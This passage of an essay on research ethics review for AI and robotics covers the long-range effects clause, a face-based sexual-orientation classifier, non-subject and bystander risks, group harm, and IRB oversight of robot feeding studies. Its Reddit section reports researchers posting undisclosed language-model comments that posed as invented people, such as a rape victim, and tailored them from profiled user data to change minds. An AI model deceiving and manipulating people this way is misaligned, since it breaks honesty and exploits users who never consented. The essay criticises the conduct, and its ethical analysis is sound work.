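This is a good reason to be modest about distant effects, but it does not justify the asymmetry. A board that cannot foresee the harm a finding will do in ten years cannot foresee the good either, and should leave out both. Some harms are easier to foresee than others. Hurley's example is a program that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it favored white patients over black patients who were equally in need. The designers had used past spending as a measure of medical need, and less had been spent on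 black patients because they had poorer access to care. A reviewer who asked what the program was trained to predict might have caught the problem before any hospital used it.

Hurley argued in the PRIMR follow-up that this kind of failure is typical of AI. A system that learns from past decisions will tend to repeat them, and people often cannot see how it reached its answer. Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, take a similar view of software that learns from patients' data and then recommends biased diagnoses or insurance payments. They consider the clause an unnecessary restriction on IRBs and argue that IRBs cannot "in good conscience" ignore what research does to communities and public health.

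The danger that review will become political is harder to answer. The reader who wanted boards to subtract harms also recalled a meeting where it became clear that some IRB staff would consider research supporting gun control harmful. Other staff would presumably say the same of research that weakened the case for it. Board members can usually agree that a burn is bad for a volunteer, whatever their politics, but they don't agree on whether cheaper surveillance or fewer factory jobs would be bad for the country, and the researcher has no obvious shared standard to appeal to. The clause's example is public policy, so its drafters may have had this danger in mind, though they did not say so.

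Boards already make some contestable judgments when they decide that knowledge is important, so the clause does not keep politics out of review altogether. Still, people who value academic freedom have reason to worry more about a board that could stop a study because it dislikes the implications than about one that lets a study go ahead because it overrates the study's importance. Hurley acknowledged the tradition of academic freedom but thought it compatible with asking scientists to think about the uses of their work, particularly when taxpayers fund it.

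Defenders can also argue that an IRB is only one part of the system and that somebody else should deal with the long-term effects of knowledge. The commission's 1978 comment is compatible with this argument, because the commission accepted that an institution might consider those effects in its own decisions. On this view, a board that ignores those effects is no more biased than a building inspector who ignores a shop's prices. The defense is sound only if somebody else does consider the effects, and for most AI research, nobody with the power to change the project is required to do so.

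### Inferring sexual orientation from faces

In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University announced that software could guess whether people were gay from photographs of their faces. They had collected pictures from public profiles on an American dating site and inferred each person's orientation from the gender of the partners they sought. Their main sample contained 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people, all of them white. Existing face-recognition software reduced each picture to a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model learned which numbers went with which orientation.

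The model picked out the gay man 81 percent of the time when shown one picture each of a gay man and a straight man, and its accuracy for women was 71 percent. With five pictures of each person, accuracy rose to 91 percent for men and 83 percent for women. Online workers who judged single pictures were right 61 percent of the time for men and 54 percent for women.

These figures make the software sound more accurate than it would be in practice, because gay people are a minority. When the researchers simulated a group of 1,000 men of whom 70 were gay, only 47 of the 100 men the software ranked most likely to be gay were gay. A government that arrested all 100 would also have persecuted 53 straight men.

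Stanford's IRB had approved the study. After the outcry, the journal that had accepted the paper took a second look at the ethics and then published it. Two American gay rights organizations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called the research dangerous and flawed and complained that it left out people who were not white. Other researchers argued that the model had picked up on glasses, makeup, beards and camera angles rather than the face itself. PRIMR's account stresses the objection that repressive governments might use such technology where homosexuality is illegal. Wang and Kosinski replied that they had used widely available tools and wanted to warn people of a threat that already existed.

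The harm from doing the study was small. The people on the dating site had not agreed to take part, and a leak of the researchers' files could have exposed them, although their profiles were already public. A board could reasonably ask how the team stored the pictures and whether it needed names, and then approve the study.

Nearly all the harms the critics feared would come from using the results. A police force, an employer or a suspicious parent might run the same kind of software on someone who had never visited the site. Under the clause, a board must disregard these harms, even to the gay men and women in the sample, who would be in no more danger than other gay people.

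The case illustrates the complaint about lopsidedness. The researchers claimed that the study's benefit was a warning, which would help people only if legislators, companies or the public acted on it. A board could count this effect of applying the knowledge as part of the knowledge's importance, but it could not weigh against it the risk that the paper would give a government the idea.

### The persuasion experiment on Reddit

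In April 2025 the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, told users that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on them. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a point to anyone who changes their mind. Over about four months, the researchers had posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models without revealing where they came from.

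The team compared three kinds of AI comment. Some made generic arguments, and others came from a model trained on comments that had won points in the past. For the rest, a language model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the argument to them. In a draft summary, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones. In some comments, the models wrote as invented people: a male rape victim, a trauma counselor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

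An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the plan a year earlier. According to the university, the committee considered the project exceptionally challenging. It gave the researchers nonbinding advice to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers told users nothing until they had finished and broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. The moderators also complained that the team had switched to personalized arguments without going back to the committee.

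After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially declined to block publication, saying the findings were important and the risks to users minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish.

Critics objected almost entirely to what the researchers had done to people. The moderators called the experiment psychological manipulation of users who had never agreed to take part. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion with old posts from the same forum, without interfering in live discussions. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment morally and legally wrong.

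A US board would have had many issues to weigh without reaching the long-range effects clause. The users who received replies were clearly human subjects, since the researchers communicated with them and recorded whether they changed their minds. Someone who had been raped might have confided in a fictitious fellow victim. The researchers also profiled people's politics and ethnicity. They would have needed a waiver of consent, and the OpenAI study would have made it harder to argue that the research could not practicably be done without one.

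The results could also do harm by showing propagandists which kind of comment works best. A US board would have had to ignore that harm, but it could have counted the value of warning the public about AI persuasion, which was the researchers' main justification. The same imbalance arose in the study of faces, but it matters less here because what the experiment did to users was enough reason for a board to refuse or change it.

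The experiment also shows that the clause does not exclude every effect on politics. The comments were meant to change people's minds, and many of the forum's debates are about public policy. If the AI had talked some users into voting differently, the experiment itself would have caused this, without anybody applying the results, so the clause would not have stopped a US board from considering the effect on those users. It is less clear whether the board could also have considered the many people who read the comments without replying, because the researchers gathered no information about them.

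## People put at risk who are not subjects

Research itself can harm people who would not normally count as human subjects, such as a visitor hit by the feeding arm or someone who read the AI comments on Reddit without replying.

SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) defines a non-subject as a living person who faces research risk, or is likely to, without meeting the legal definition of a human subject. The committee avoided the word "bystander" because it suggests someone who is physically present, and a study can also harm people at a distance. Most philosophers who write about the problem use "bystander" or "third party" instead.

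Non-subjects include subjects' families and sexual partners, research staff, other people at the site, and the communities that subjects come from. In one of the committee's examples, a university fits some dormitory rooms with plumbing that runs on recycled wastewater, with the consent of the residents but not of their visitors. In another, researchers interview people at home about sexually transmitted diseases, and a neighbor who hears what the study is about draws conclusions about the whole household. People generally remain non-subjects even if researchers collect information about them to find out whether the study has harmed them, for example by asking a bruised passer-by what happened.

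### "Subjects or others"

The Common Rule mentions non-subjects mainly when it deals with problems that have already happened. Institutions must have written procedures for promptly reporting "unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020) mentions risks only to subjects. A laboratory whose robot arm injures a visitor may therefore have to report the accident to a board that had no duty to ask beforehand how the laboratory would keep visitors out of reach. The one exception is research on pregnant women, where a board must weigh the risk to the fetus before approval.

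The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks this restriction makes sense. In *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007), he argued that boards already find it hard to balance risks to subjects against the importance of knowledge, and that ignoring risks to other people makes the task more manageable. SACHRP pointed out that nothing in the regulations forbids boards from considering those risks. It also noted that from 1975 the government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who had probably caught syphilis because of the Tuskegee study. The Tuskegee scandal led Congress to require IRBs, but the approval criteria still leave out risks to people like these.

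### What SACHRP recommended

In March 2022 the committee recommended that, when reviewing a study, IRBs identify risks to non-subjects and try to reduce them. It said many boards already do so routinely. It wanted boards to take particular responsibility for people who may not know about a risk and so cannot protect themselves, such as the sexual partner of someone testing a new barrier contraceptive.

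To limit the work, the committee proposed that boards review these risks only when they are greater than minimal. It suggested four measures for deciding which of them matter:

- probability, or how likely the harm is;
- magnitude, or how severe or extensive it would be;
- foreseeability, or whether researchers could predict it, for instance from earlier tests or similar studies;
- causal proximity, or how directly it stems from the research.

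The committee treated foreseeability and probability as different things because an unlikely accident can be easy to foresee, while a common harm may go unforeseen if nobody has tried the procedure before.

The requirement of causal proximity excludes many harms that research causes only indirectly. The committee counted a relative's illness as a direct result of the research if the relative caught it from a volunteer in an infection study. If the relative then had a rare toxic reaction to an off-label treatment, the board would not need to consider the reaction, because it would be a direct effect of the treatment.

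Other cases are less clear. The committee imagined a trial of an operation from which half the patients would recover slowly. It treated the harm to their families as remote, even if common and serious, because it would depend on each family's circumstances. But if a man takes two months off work to nurse his wife, that is a fairly direct effect of the operation. A family's circumstances affect how likely and how large the harm is, not what causes it.

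Many institutions have committees for radiation and biological hazards, as well as occupational health staff, and SACHRP said boards should be able to rely on them where they have the expertise and authority. It suggested that institutions consider putting the arrangement into a written policy. None of its examples was a committee for robots, so the nearest equivalent in robotics is probably the workplace safety office.

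Boards may also arrange for someone to warn non-subjects, though the committee accepted that a warning is not always feasible and can harm the subject. For example, telling a man's partner about a study may reveal that he is in it. Each institution decides whether to follow these recommendations.

### A robot in a corridor or on a sidewalk

Suppose a team tests whether a delivery robot can find its way along a hospital corridor and records only the robot's path, so the people in the corridor are not subjects. If the robot passes 500 people a day for 20 days, and engineers expect it to bump into one in every 5,000 people it passes, it will hit about two people during the test. A light robot at walking pace might leave a bruise, but a heavy one could knock down a frail patient and break a hip. Both accidents are foreseeable and would result directly from the research.

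SACHRP did not say whether "minimal" refers to the risk to each person or to everyone together. One chance in 5,000 of a bruise is probably no worse than the ordinary risk of walking in a busy corridor, so a board that considered each person separately could ignore the light robot. But the bioethicist Nir Eyal observed at a workshop summarized in OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) that the chance of somebody getting hurt rises with the number of third parties. A team should not be able to dismiss two likely collisions because it has spread the risk over thousands of people.

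A safety office should handle this risk, because its staff can test the brakes and set a speed limit even if the IRB never hears of the project. The committee's recommendations apply only when a board is reviewing a study, and a navigation test that gathers no information about people has no human subjects. If the team also recorded how nurses reacted to the robot, the project might go to the board, which could then ask about everyone else in the corridor. The patients' protection should not depend on whether the team is also studying the nurses.

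People on a sidewalk often interact with a robot they encounter. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reports that children got in the way of early public robots after discovering they could play with the sensors, so a reviewer can foresee that some children will run up to a robot. For *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025), researchers filmed a robot in public for 15.5 hours, during which 29 passers-by helped it when it was uncertain. The researchers interviewed 24 of the helpers and 21 people who had walked on. A university ethics committee approved the study, and the team did not seek consent from people the camera caught incidentally. Under the US definition, the helpers would be subjects, but someone who only walked through the shot probably would not be.

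The owner or manager of a public place can also refuse entry to a robot. For *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024), the organizations that manage two New York squares gave researchers permission to work there. Such an organization can insist on an attendant, but it cannot consent on behalf of everyone who crosses the square. Sometimes researchers only watch a company's delivery robots, which *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) notes are outside their control. In that case a collision is not a research risk, because the robot would have been there anyway.

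*Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) warns that delivery robots may obstruct walkways. If one blocks a wheelchair user during a two-week trial, the safety office can tell the team to keep it away from curb ramps. Topic-level review becomes relevant if the trial succeeds and companies deploy many such robots, because wheelchair users will then suffer the same kind of harm on a larger scale, from the use of the results rather than from the trial itself.

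### A home robot that films visitors

Suppose a family agrees to test a robot whose cameras record the living room, and a neighbor who has not agreed to take part visits. The robot will almost certainly film her. The recording will probably never harm her, but any harm could be serious. SACHRP was concerned about recordings that could expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects or reputation. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* mentions a participant who feared that location tracking could create legal trouble for undocumented people traveling with someone in a study.

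The neighbor may be a subject. The committee described people recorded by accident in public as non-subjects, but footage from a living room is private, and it identifies her if the family greets her by name on camera. At the OHRP workshop, David Lounsbury, who studies health behavior, said that boards should treat such third parties as subjects. The board would then have to require her consent or decide that it could waive that requirement.

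The IRB should handle this risk whichever view it adopts, because boards regularly deal with recordings and how researchers store them, while a safety office has little to contribute. *Evaluating Users' Experiences of a Child Multimodal Wearable Device*, a study of a recording device that children wear at home, suggests a procedure. Relatives and carers who were part of the child's routine could appear in the recordings if they consented. When a neighbor or delivery worker came, the parent would have to switch the device off, or change the family's routine to avoid such people. The recordings may then be less true to ordinary life. An IRB could require the same procedure for a robot. Topic-level review should address whether the police should have access to footage from millions of such robots in a few years.

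### A laboratory assistant beside a moving arm

A powerful robot arm can break an assistant's bones. The danger is foreseeable, the research would directly cause the injury, and the probability of injury depends largely on how often the assistant has to reach into the arm's path. This risk may be more serious than the neighbor's on all four measures. SACHRP nevertheless thought that safety staff should generally manage occupational risks, because employers are already responsible for warning employees of dangers and teaching them to work safely. The measures help a board decide whether a risk deserves attention, but they don't help much in deciding who can best reduce it.

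The safety office should therefore handle the risk to the assistant, and the IRB should check that the office knows about the arm. A barrier that protects the assistant will usually protect a visitor too. The committee said that boards may have a larger role when research takes staff into dangerous settings, and that some universities rely on them to help students plan for this. A student installing robots alone in strangers' homes could benefit from such help.

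### Whether IRBs should protect bystanders

The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman makes the best-known case for giving IRBs this job in *Why IRBs should protect bystanders in human research* (2020). He argues that bystanders are entitled to protection and that IRBs are in the best position to make this clear to researchers and sponsors. Under his proposal, a board would sometimes assess the protections itself and sometimes only certify that another body, such as a drug regulator, had taken adequate measures.

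Hardly anyone disputes that bystanders deserve some protection. They have not agreed to the risk, and they usually get nothing in return. Wikler (2020) argues against Kimmelman's proposal in *Bystanders and ethical review of research*, but even he accepts that ignoring serious potential harm to bystanders may be unethical.

Walen (2020), in *Using, risking, and consent*, sees a moral difference between putting subjects at risk and putting bystanders at risk. Researchers use subjects to carry out the study, so they normally need consent before exposing them to substantial risk, but they do not use bystanders in this way. This helps explain why a team may send a robot down a street without asking every pedestrian, just as a shop may send a van. The team should still make sure that the robot is safe.

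It is less obvious that IRBs are the best protectors. Hausman made four objections:

1. Protecting third parties requires general policies, and IRBs have no formal way to coordinate their decisions.
2. IRBs see only research with human subjects, but other research endangers third parties too.
3. Protecting third parties may compete with protecting subjects.
4. Third parties usually cannot consent, so they need stricter standards than subjects do, and a board that handled both would probably apply the same ones.

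The second objection is the strongest in robotics, as the corridor test shows. The fourth is weaker because IRBs already have a standard for people who have not consented. They may waive a subject's consent only if the risk is minimal. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a research ethics specialist, argued at the OHRP workshop that comparisons within research ethics support the same limit for third parties who do not consent.

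This limit fits awkwardly with SACHRP's advice that boards review only risks above minimal. If both are right, whenever a board takes up a risk to people who have not consented, it should reduce the risk to minimal or refuse the study. Fernandez Lynch also considered a looser standard from negligence law, which lets people impose reasonable risks on others without asking, as drivers do. She thought the choice between the two standards depends on whether research risks are special. It is hard to see why they would be for a robot on a public sidewalk, since a collision would injure a pedestrian in the same way whether a company or a university ran the robot.

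Hausman still found the case against IRBs powerful in 2021, but asked which other institution could do the job. According to the University of Washington's *Clinical trials' ethical liability*, the bioethicist Seema Shah and her co-authors proposed that funding agencies take the lead on bystander risk. The agencies would watch for proposals that pose substantial risk to people who cannot protect themselves, and would draw on a national database of reviewers. This might work well for vaccine trials, but it would not cover a robot that a company tests with its own money.

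Wikler challenges the need for prior review to protect bystanders. Prior review burdens research, and Wikler holds that it is justified because sound science conflicts with humane treatment of subjects, which has led to serious abuses. Wikler argues that this reason does not apply to bystanders.

Protecting a laboratory assistant from injury does not conflict with the aims of an experiment, but protecting some other bystanders can. In some HIV trials, researchers interrupt participants' treatment to see whether the virus returns. If they restart the drugs too readily, the trial may fail, and if they wait, participants are more likely to infect their partners, as has happened in rare cases. Robotics research involves a milder form of this conflict. Warning signs make a street test safer but pedestrians' behavior less natural, and switching off a home robot for visitors leaves gaps in the data.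 It would be sensible for IRBs to review the risks that researchers have a scientific reason to leave in place, and for safety offices to handle the rest.

Wikler also argues that research affects the public in so many ways over time that the class of bystanders could expand without limit. This would be decisive if boards had to protect everyone whom research ever affects, but Kimmelman does not propose that. At the OHRP workshop, he defined bystander risk as a direct consequence of research activities for identifiable individuals or groups, excluding harm from the knowledge gained. Hausman had also accepted in 2007 that general rules could keep the boards' task feasible.

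The limit is still unclear. Participants at the workshop disagreed about the word "identifiable" because a volunteer in an HIV trial may infect a casual partner whom nobody could have named beforehand. Similarly, a team testing a robot on a sidewalk cannot know which pedestrians will be there, but it can count how many people usually are and measure how quickly the robot stops. It would be better to ask whether researchers can estimate and reduce the risk than whether they can name the people who face it.

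### Harm to groups

A study can also harm people as members of a group, whether or not they took part. Researchers at Arizona State University had biological samples from members of the Havasupai, a small Native American tribe, and the samples were later used in studies that could stigmatize the whole tribe. The studies also affected members who had never given a sample, and a lawsuit followed. *Growing Ethical Concerns on Group Harm in ‘Data-Centric’ Research* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reports that deaf people in studies by Maya Sabatello of Columbia University feared that others would use their data to try to eliminate their community. Removing names from the data does not prevent these harms, because they do not depend on who the individuals are.

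In 2022 SACHRP took two positions on group harm that are hard to reconcile. In March it wanted boards to consider stigma from a study's results. Its example was research on aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders, which could stigmatize the family of any teenager with a criminal record. SACHRP thought careful design and publication might reduce this direct effect. It thought the possibility that the authorities would respond by putting such families under surveillance was too speculative for a board to consider, and it used the long-range effects clause to separate the two. In October, writing about AI, SACHRP expected most IRBs to read the same clause as excluding protection against group harms from profiling or existing bias, even though the October document also incorporates the March recommendations.

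Two differences explain part of the conflict. The committee recommended what boards should do in March and predicted what most would do in October. Also, stigma can begin as soon as people read a paper, whereas profiling requires somebody to use the software. But the committee also said in March that IRBs commonly consider risks to communities, which is hard to reconcile with its October prediction. Hausman's reading of the rule is stricter than either document because it excludes all harm from findings, however quickly the harm follows.

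The prediction is probably closer to what boards do. Sabatello told Kusterbeck that IRB members who worry about risks to a group often feel they can't require researchers to make changes, and tend instead to add warnings to the consent form, which group members outside the study never see.

Suppose a team trains software to detect depression from people's voices, and the software gives higher scores to speakers of one dialect. Under the March recommendations, a board could ask the team to consult speakers of that dialect and to explain in the paper that the software may be misjudging them. The board could not consider whether an insurer might buy the software and charge those speakers more. That may well be the greater harm, and it would be a matter for topic-level review.

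## An assistive robot in a laboratory user study: which reviewer takes which risk

Suppose the laboratory with the feeding arm invites eight people who cannot lift a spoon, and the arm feeds each of them one lunch. Each volunteer sits in a wheelchair at a table and picks bites on a tablet. The arm spears the food and brings it to the volunteer's mouth. One researcher eats with the volunteer, one takes notes, and one watches the software. Several teams have recently run similar studies, so a reviewer can learn from them what might go wrong.

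### Three feeding studies

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues describe a robot arm that people control from their own phone or tablet. Five participants and one "community researcher" each ate a meal with it on a university campus. The community researcher, who has quadriplegia, helped design the system and is an author of the paper. He later fed himself 10 meals with it at home over five days. The University of Washington's IRB approved both studies.

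The software stops the arm if the fork meets more than 1 newton of force, about the weight of a small apple, on its way to the face. The limit is 4 newtons for most other movements and about 50 for spearing food. Near the mouth, the fork moved at no more than 10 centimeters per second for the first participant and 12 for the others. A separate program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and the emergency stop button are connected, and the arm halts if that program sends no signal for half a second.

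For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) consulted 21 people who need help with meals, then had a robot feed two of them, both community researchers, three meals each at home. The user and the experimenter each had an emergency stop, and the fork was built to break off under excessive force. Users could also ask the robot in ordinary language to behave differently. A language model turned each request into new settings, and the software rejected any setting outside the ranges the team chose in advance.

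In *WAFFLE*, Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) studied when a robot should offer the next bite. Their system uses a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat to detect chewing, talking and head movements. They trained it on data from 14 people without impairments, compared it with two simpler methods on 15 more, and tried it with two disabled people at home. IRBs at Carnegie Mellon and Cornell approved the work.

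Nanavati and colleagues published an unusually frank log of what went wrong in the campus study, though nobody seems to have been hurt. During one meal the arm made a very large, unexpected movement above the plate. A researcher pressed the emergency stop, but the press did not register, so a colleague shut down the software. The team blamed a worn adapter but, according to the log, replaced it only after the next person's meal. During that meal the arm made another large movement, and the diner pressed the emergency stop himself, which worked.

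The team then changed the software to reject such movements. At a later meal the new limit ruled out the only movement the arm could find, so a researcher raised the limit and restarted the program while the participant waited. Relaxing a safety limit mid-session was probably harmless here, but an IRB could require the team to name in advance who may change a limit and when. It could also require the team to test the emergency stop before every meal and to suspend the study if the stop fails.

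### Injury, choking and fatigue

The IRB will probably first consider whether the fork could injure a volunteer. It can require low limits on force and speed, a soft utensil, trials on a dummy, and an operator who has practiced shutting the system down. It should also ask whether each volunteer can press the emergency stop, because someone who cannot move their arms cannot use a button on the table. The simplest check is to have every volunteer stop the robot arm once before any food is on the fork.

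Software limits stop working if the software fails, so some teams add a mechanical one. *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Chang, Yow and colleagues, 2025) describes a plastic attachment that snaps at about 65 newtons, roughly the weight of a 6.5-kilogram bag. That is far more force than a person would want applied inside their mouth, so a board should treat the attachment as a last resort and not as a reason to accept weaker software limits.

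Sometimes the risk comes from the condition a study uses for comparison. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) describes a robot that adapts its behavior to its surroundings. Five people aged 20 to 26 tried it for each of two tasks, feeding and meal preparation. A scientist would like to compare such a robot with one that has no constraints, but the team left that version out where the robot handled sharp tools. If they had not, an IRB could have required them to.

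The risk of choking is less obvious to an engineer. One comparison method in Padmanabha and colleagues' study offered food every 45 seconds, whether or not the person had finished chewing. A healthy student can wait, but a person with a weak swallow may feel hurried. One person whom Jenamani and colleagues consulted has a breathing tube in the neck and has to eat slowly. The way a person controls the robot can also add to the risk. The community researcher on the campus study operated his phone with a mouth joystick, which he "clicked" by sucking air through a straw, and Nanavati and colleagues note that this can be a choking hazard while chewing.

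For choking, the IRB can require:

- a swallowing assessment before anyone enrolls, and a menu that suits each person's usual diet;
- a person in the room who knows how to help someone who is choking, and who has no other job during the meal;
- an arm that backs away from the face when somebody stops it, if it can do so safely;
- quick-release buckles if the team straps volunteers into a wheelchair, as Padmanabha and colleagues did to imitate paralysis.

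Fatigue is more likely than injury or choking. In the campus study, a typical bite took between one and almost two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. All five participants were at the table for more than 50 minutes, and one took only 15 bites in that time. A woman who used a stylus had to pull herself sideways on her armrest to reach the top of her phone. The board can ask for breaks, full pay for people who stop early, and an ordinary lunch with someone to help them eat it, so that nobody leaves hungry because the robot was slow.

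### Video, pressure and capacity to consent

Researchers film these meals because they need to time every bite. In the campus study, one camera recorded the participant, the robot and the dining companion, while another pointed at the participant's phone or tablet, where it may capture a private message. Some people also do not want strangers to watch them being fed. The IRB can require the team to get separate permission for analyzing a recording and for showing it in public, and to let participants see a clip before publishing it.

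Leaving out names does little to hide the identities of people with rare injuries. Nanavati and colleagues list each participant's exact age, sex and impairment, which may be enough for an acquaintance to recognize them. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) give age ranges rather than exact ages for the six disabled people they asked to imagine a robot that helps at restaurants. An IRB can ask for age ranges with almost no loss to the science.

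Volunteers can feel pressure to take part from the people they depend on. In *Kiri-Spoon* (2025), four residents and some occupational therapists at The Virginia Home, a care home, compared two spoons on a feeding robot. A resident may find it awkward to refuse a therapist they will see again the next day. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) describes a study that recruited 10 adults with severe impairments from an existing disability registry, which probably creates less pressure. Families and paid carers can also pressure volunteers, especially if they hope the robot will save them work.

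The board can require that the invitation come from someone not involved in the person's care, that the person answer in private, and that the care home not learn who refused. It can also review the payment, though these studies paid modest amounts, with $25 an hour plus travel for the campus meals and $50 for a session in the study by Kashyap and colleagues.

Community researchers face a different kind of pressure. The man who tested the arm at home had taken over from a friend who died a few months before a planned trial in the friend's home, and he wanted to honor that work. That motive is admirable, but it could make it harder for him to quit partway through the week. A board could ask someone outside the team to check in with him during that time.

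Paralysis does not affect a person's capacity to consent, and a board that assumes it does will insult most of the volunteers. But some people who need help with eating do have dementia or a brain injury. The IRB can require the researcher to check these volunteers' understanding by asking them to explain the study. If a person cannot decide, a legally authorized representative may have to consent, but the team should still stop if the person turns away from the fork. People who cannot sign need another way to record consent, such as a spoken answer before a witness.

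In one of the sessions that Kashyap and colleagues held, a carer helped the participant understand the scenarios. The participant might not have been able to take part without this help, but a helper can easily begin to answer for the person. The board can request that the researcher ask volunteers directly whether they want to take part.

### A hidden operator

Roboticists call an experiment with a hidden operator a "Wizard of Oz" study. Padmanabha and colleagues ran one with eight of their first 14 participants. The researchers told these eight that the robot was fully autonomous, but one of the team watched for chewing, talking and glances and held down a button to move the fork. The team wanted consistent movements to train the software on and to see how people react when an apparently autonomous robot gets the timing wrong. When the researchers explained the setup afterward, none of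 the eight said they had suspected it.

The deception probably did little harm, though some people would mind learning that a stranger had been studying their mouth. A human operator can see that somebody is about to cough, which is a good safety reason to use one in an early trial. But a participant who believes that the robot itself can detect a cough may trust it too much.

The IRB should first ask whether the study needs the deception. The other six participants moved the fork themselves with a button, and their data were also useful because they captured preferences that the hidden operator could not know. If the deception is necessary, the board can require written rules for the operator and a truthful account of every physical risk. It can also require that participants receive an explanation afterward and can then withdraw their data.

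Researchers may withhold or alter required parts of the consent information only if the study poses minimal risk, the same limit that applies to waiving consent. If the board decides that putting a fork in the mouth of someone with a weak swallow poses more than minimal risk, the team must find a way to tell volunteers what they need to know. One option is to say that a person may control some of the robot's movements, without saying which.

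Disabled volunteers have more at stake than students. In the study for *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, an operator controlled the arm so that it would perform as well as an ideal future robot. A person whose daily life such a robot would change could leave with false hopes unless someone explains that the robot cannot yet perform this well without an operator. The researchers left out feeding and handing over objects, which removed most of the physical danger.

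### Attachment, and losing the robot

The feeding arm has no face and says very little, so participants are unlikely to become attached to it over one lunch. The risk of attachment is greater with a social robot, which people are supposed to treat as a companion, particularly if a lonely person lives with it for weeks. An IRB can forbid scripts in which the robot claims to have feelings for the participant. It can also require the team to tell participants at the start what date the robot will be taken away, and to call a week or two after that date to ask how they are.

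When a study ends, people may miss a robot's help more than its company. One person Jenamani and colleagues consulted had used a mechanical feeder for over 20 years, until it stopped working four months before the interview. In the five-day home trial, an occupational therapist judged that the community researcher went from "dependent" at meals to needing only supervision. He described feeding himself after so many years of paralysis as "weirdly empowering."

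The board can require the team to tell participants, before they agree to take part, whether they can keep the robot, and to help them find a commercial product if they cannot. It cannot reasonably require a laboratory to maintain a prototype forever, because few teams could afford home trials on those terms and a prototype may be dangerous without an engineer nearby. If participants use the robot for only a single lunch, telling them honestly whether they can keep it is probably enough.

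### When the robot is a medical device

In the United States, whether something is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A robot arm that hands out sweets at a trade fair is not a medical device, but one for feeding people with paralysis probably is, since federal device rules already cover eating aids that serve a medical purpose.

A device is investigational when it is the object of an investigation, according to Northeastern University's *Significant vs Nonsignificant Risk Devices* (2024). The University of Nevada, Las Vegas (UNLV, 2023) tells its researchers that a study meant to evaluate the safety or effectiveness of such a device must follow the Food and Drug Administration's investigational device rules. A team that counts how many bites reach the mouth is evaluating effectiveness, so it should expect the rules to apply. Some studies are exempt, such as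 those that use a device already on sale in the way its label describes. *Kiri-Spoon* fits a new spoon to a commercial robot, which changes the device, so the exemption is no longer obvious.

The IRB must then make a decision that it does not face in other studies. It has to determine whether the device poses a significant risk, unless the agency has already done so. The process usually runs as follows:

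1. The sponsor, who in a university study is often the researcher, judges the risk and gives the board the reasons.
2. The board decides at a full meeting, according to a flow chart from Oregon State University (2016), or refers the question to the agency.
3. If the risk is significant, the study may not start until the agency has approved an application called an investigational device exemption.
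4. If it is not, the study follows shorter rules on labeling, consent, monitoring and records, and the device may not be promoted as if it were proven.

UCSF's *Significant vs. Non-Significant Risk Devices* refers researchers to the federal regulations' definition of a significant risk device. Implants, life-support devices and devices important for treating disease meet the definition if they present a potential for serious risk to a subject's health, safety or welfare. So does any other device that presents such a potential, and this last category is the relevant one for a feeding arm.

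*Medical Devices*, from the commercial IRB company Advarra, warns against confusing this label with minimal risk, which is a separate determination. A study can exceed minimal risk without creating a potential for serious injury.

Suppose the arm in the imaginary lunch stops a few centimeters from the mouth, the fork is silicone, and every volunteer can lean forward for a bite or turn away. A board would probably find no significant risk. If the arm instead puts a metal fork inside the mouth of someone who cannot move their head, a serious injury may still be unlikely but is clearly possible, and the board could reasonably call the risk significant or ask the FDA. FDA guidance gives examples of significant-risk and nonsignificant-risk devices to help boards decide.

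Nobody has to report a finding of nonsignificant risk to the agency. The College of St. Scholastica's *SOP #40 Research Studies Involving Investigational Medical Devices* points out that a researcher may therefore carry out the whole study without the agency knowing. For most feeding robots, then, the IRB is the only outside body that examines the device before a volunteer uses it.

### What robot safety standards add

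Few IRB members can tell whether a robot's brakes are adequate, but engineering standards help them judge. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes one for robots that work around people outside factories. Jenamani and colleagues classed their robot as a "physical assistant robot" under the 2014 edition and matched its features to the standard's principles. For example, the robot goes into a safe state if it detects a head where the user's head should not be, such as that of a carer behind the wheelchair. This is useful evidence, but the team assessed its own robot, so a board could ask an engineer from outside the laboratory to check the assessment.

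The standards only partly cover feeding robots. ISO's revised edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached its final draft by June 2026. It deals with physical contact between people and robots but is not intended to cover medical applications, so if the arm is a medical device, the team will also need standards for medical equipment. ISO (2025) also excludes medical and healthcare robots from its standard for industrial robots. Laboratories nevertheless feed people with arms that are common in factories, such as the UR5 in *A Pivot-Based Kirigami Utensil for Hand-Held and Robot-Assisted Feeding* (2026). Certification for use on a production line is little evidence that the same arm is safe for feeding a person.

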